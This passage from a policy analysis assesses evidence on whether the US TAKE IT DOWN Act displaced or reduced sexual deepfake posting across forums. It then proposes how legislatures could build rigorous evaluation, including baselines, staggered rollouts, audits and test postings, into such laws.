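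Over the 23 weeks after the vote, the excess was about 17,000 posts on Website A (23 percent), 2,400 in Website B's AI section (5 percent) and 76,000 on 4chan (15 percent). The percentages are rough shares of all posts in those sections during the study. New contributors also increased, by about 111 a week on Website A and 11 a week in Website B's AI section. 4chan is anonymous, so nobody can count its contributors.

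The 4chan section is a general request board, so the researchers read the text of 1,000 opening posts to see what people wanted. In 86.1 percent of them, the poster asked for a synthetic sexual image. Most of the targets seemed to be private individuals, and posters often described them as girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the vote and the closure moved activity around without suppressing it, which is a reasonable conclusion for these sites. In places they also write that the law's passage caused the increases, but that claim is much less certain.

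### Other explanations for the rise

The study covers the first four months of the Act's criminal penalties, and its results are evidence against the hope that a new offence would quickly deter people. It does not test the duty of hosts to remove an image within 48 hours, which began in May 2026, eight months after the data end.

On Website A, the number of posts began to rise above the control in mid-March, before the vote, and the gap was clear by mid-April. When the researchers moved the starting point to March 16, a deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act, the average gap barely changed, at 763 posts a week, but the break became about eight times sharper by their measure. Users may have anticipated the American law or reacted to the British one. Something else may also have already been drawing people to the site, which could explain the rise without either law.

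Better image generators are an obvious possible explanation. A tool that makes convincing fakes more easily would increase posts in the AI sections but have little effect on the other kinds of pornography in the control. The method assumes that the old relationship between the sections would have continued, which was doubtful in 2025 for anything that depended on AI.

The 4chan result is weaker than its size suggests. The break ranks first among only ten sections, which gives a p-value of 0.100, the lowest possible, and means a section would rank first by chance one time in ten. The site was also offline from April 14 to 25 after an incident and came back three days before the vote, so some of the later posts may reflect an uneven recovery.

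Relabelling could explain some of the increase on Website B, where users choose their own tags. If people worried about the law tagged pictures as AI-generated instead of as celebrity or fake, the AI section would grow without any increase in deepfakes. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. Posts can carry several tags, so it would be wrong to simply subtract the celebrity section's 65 from the AI section's 103.

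Some of the increase on other sites may have come from MrDeepfakes users who moved there after it closed. The study did not subtract the posts lost with MrDeepfakes, so the increase does not show that the total grew. The available numbers suggest that the loss was modest, though. Earlier researchers counted 48,734 posts on MrDeepfakes, an average of about 134 a week over its seven years. If all of that posting had moved to Website A, it would explain less than a fifth of the increase there. This comparison is rough, because MrDeepfakes may have been much busier near the end, and its viewers may have started posting elsewhere once they lost their usual source.

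A similar sequence followed FOSTA, a 2018 American law against online sex trafficking. Two large sex-advertising sites stopped operating within about two weeks of the vote in Congress. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite a 2022 study by Zeng, Danaher and Smith, which found that advertisements on offshore sites and visits to those sites rose significantly within months, while prostitution arrests and violence against women showed no apparent change. MrDeepfakes itself opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfake forum.

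These precedents make displacement likely, but a removal duty could still help. A victim may gain a great deal if an image disappears from the network her colleagues use, even if it survives on a forum they have never heard of. Such a duty has little to offer on some forums. Website A appears to ignore removal requests, and its hosting records point to Belize. Posts on 4chan disappear within days, so a request may arrive after the image has gone and the people who wanted it have saved it. Website B seems more responsive and lists over 700 people, sites and publishers whose material it has agreed not to host.

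### An evaluation plan to write into the mandate

Researchers had to draw most of this evidence from public posts because the laws provided no better data. Andres and Slivko note that even the German government's 2020 evaluation of NetzDG lacked the data to judge whether hosts had made the right decisions. A legislature can avoid this problem by writing the evaluation into the statute before the duties begin.

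Measurement should start with baseline data, which can't be collected after the law takes effect. For a year beforehand, hosts should record each report, how long they took to decide on it, how many views the content received before removal, and whether it reappeared. The year that hosts had to prepare for the TAKE IT DOWN Act would have been ideal for this.

The regulator could also check a random sample of what people see. If 0.1 percent of views are of scam advertisements with cloned voices, a sample of 100,000 views will contain about 100. Chance alone could change that count by about 28 between two samples, so the regulator could detect a fall of half but not a fall of a tenth. Checking each view for a minute would take about 1,700 hours. Sampling works badly for intimate images because a reviewer cannot tell from an image whether the person in it consented, so the regulator will have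 to rely on complaints and on digital fingerprints of known images.

Staggering the law's start dates creates a comparison group. The largest networks could begin at once, since most people use them, while the regulator draws lots to decide which of the remaining hosts begin immediately and which begin six months later. Victims whose images are on hosts in the second group would wait longer for protection, but the delay is probably justified if the result determines whether millions of later complaints go through a procedure that works. If a legislature finds a lottery unacceptable, it can apply the law first to hosts above a certain size and compare those just above the threshold with those just below.

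If abusers move from the first group of hosts to the second, harm falls in the first group and rises in the second, so comparing them overstates the law's effect. The evaluator should therefore also measure total harm across both groups, and keep counting posts on foreign forums that will never comply.

Researchers need the same access to removed items as the auditors who check for overremoval. Hosts can keep removed political posts and advertisements in a secure archive. Archiving intimate images would repeat the harm, so for these hosts should keep only the fingerprint, the complaint and the record of the decision. The law should let independent researchers apply for these data, and neither the host nor the ministry that sponsored the law should choose which researchers get access.

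Test postings show whether hosts do what they claim in their reports. The Michigan audit of X revealed a lot about one host with 50 invented images. HateAid's *1 Jahr DSA* (2025) offers a rougher check from Germany. The group counted 231 illegal items on networks including Facebook, Instagram and TikTok between April 2024 and March 2025, and complains that such content often stays up too long, or permanently, even after it is reported. Campaigners are more likely to notice failures than successes, so a regulator should draw its own sample. With 200 test images on a host that removes 90 percent in time, the result would be accurate to within about four percentage points.

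Researchers should also file some false complaints, for example about 200 plainly lawful posts, so that they can measure overremoval in the same exercise. The statute has to protect researchers from prosecution for posting the test images, which should show only invented people. Hosts should not know which accounts are part of the test.

The law needs a review date, perhaps three years after the last group of hosts becomes subject to the duty, and should state in advance which results would justify keeping the duty. A legislature might require that the typical number of views before removal has halved and that hosts wrongly remove fewer than 5 percent of the lawful test posts. Legislators can debate the exact thresholds, but they should do so before anyone knows the results, because by the review date the hosts will have paid for their systems and the ministry will have a policy to defend.
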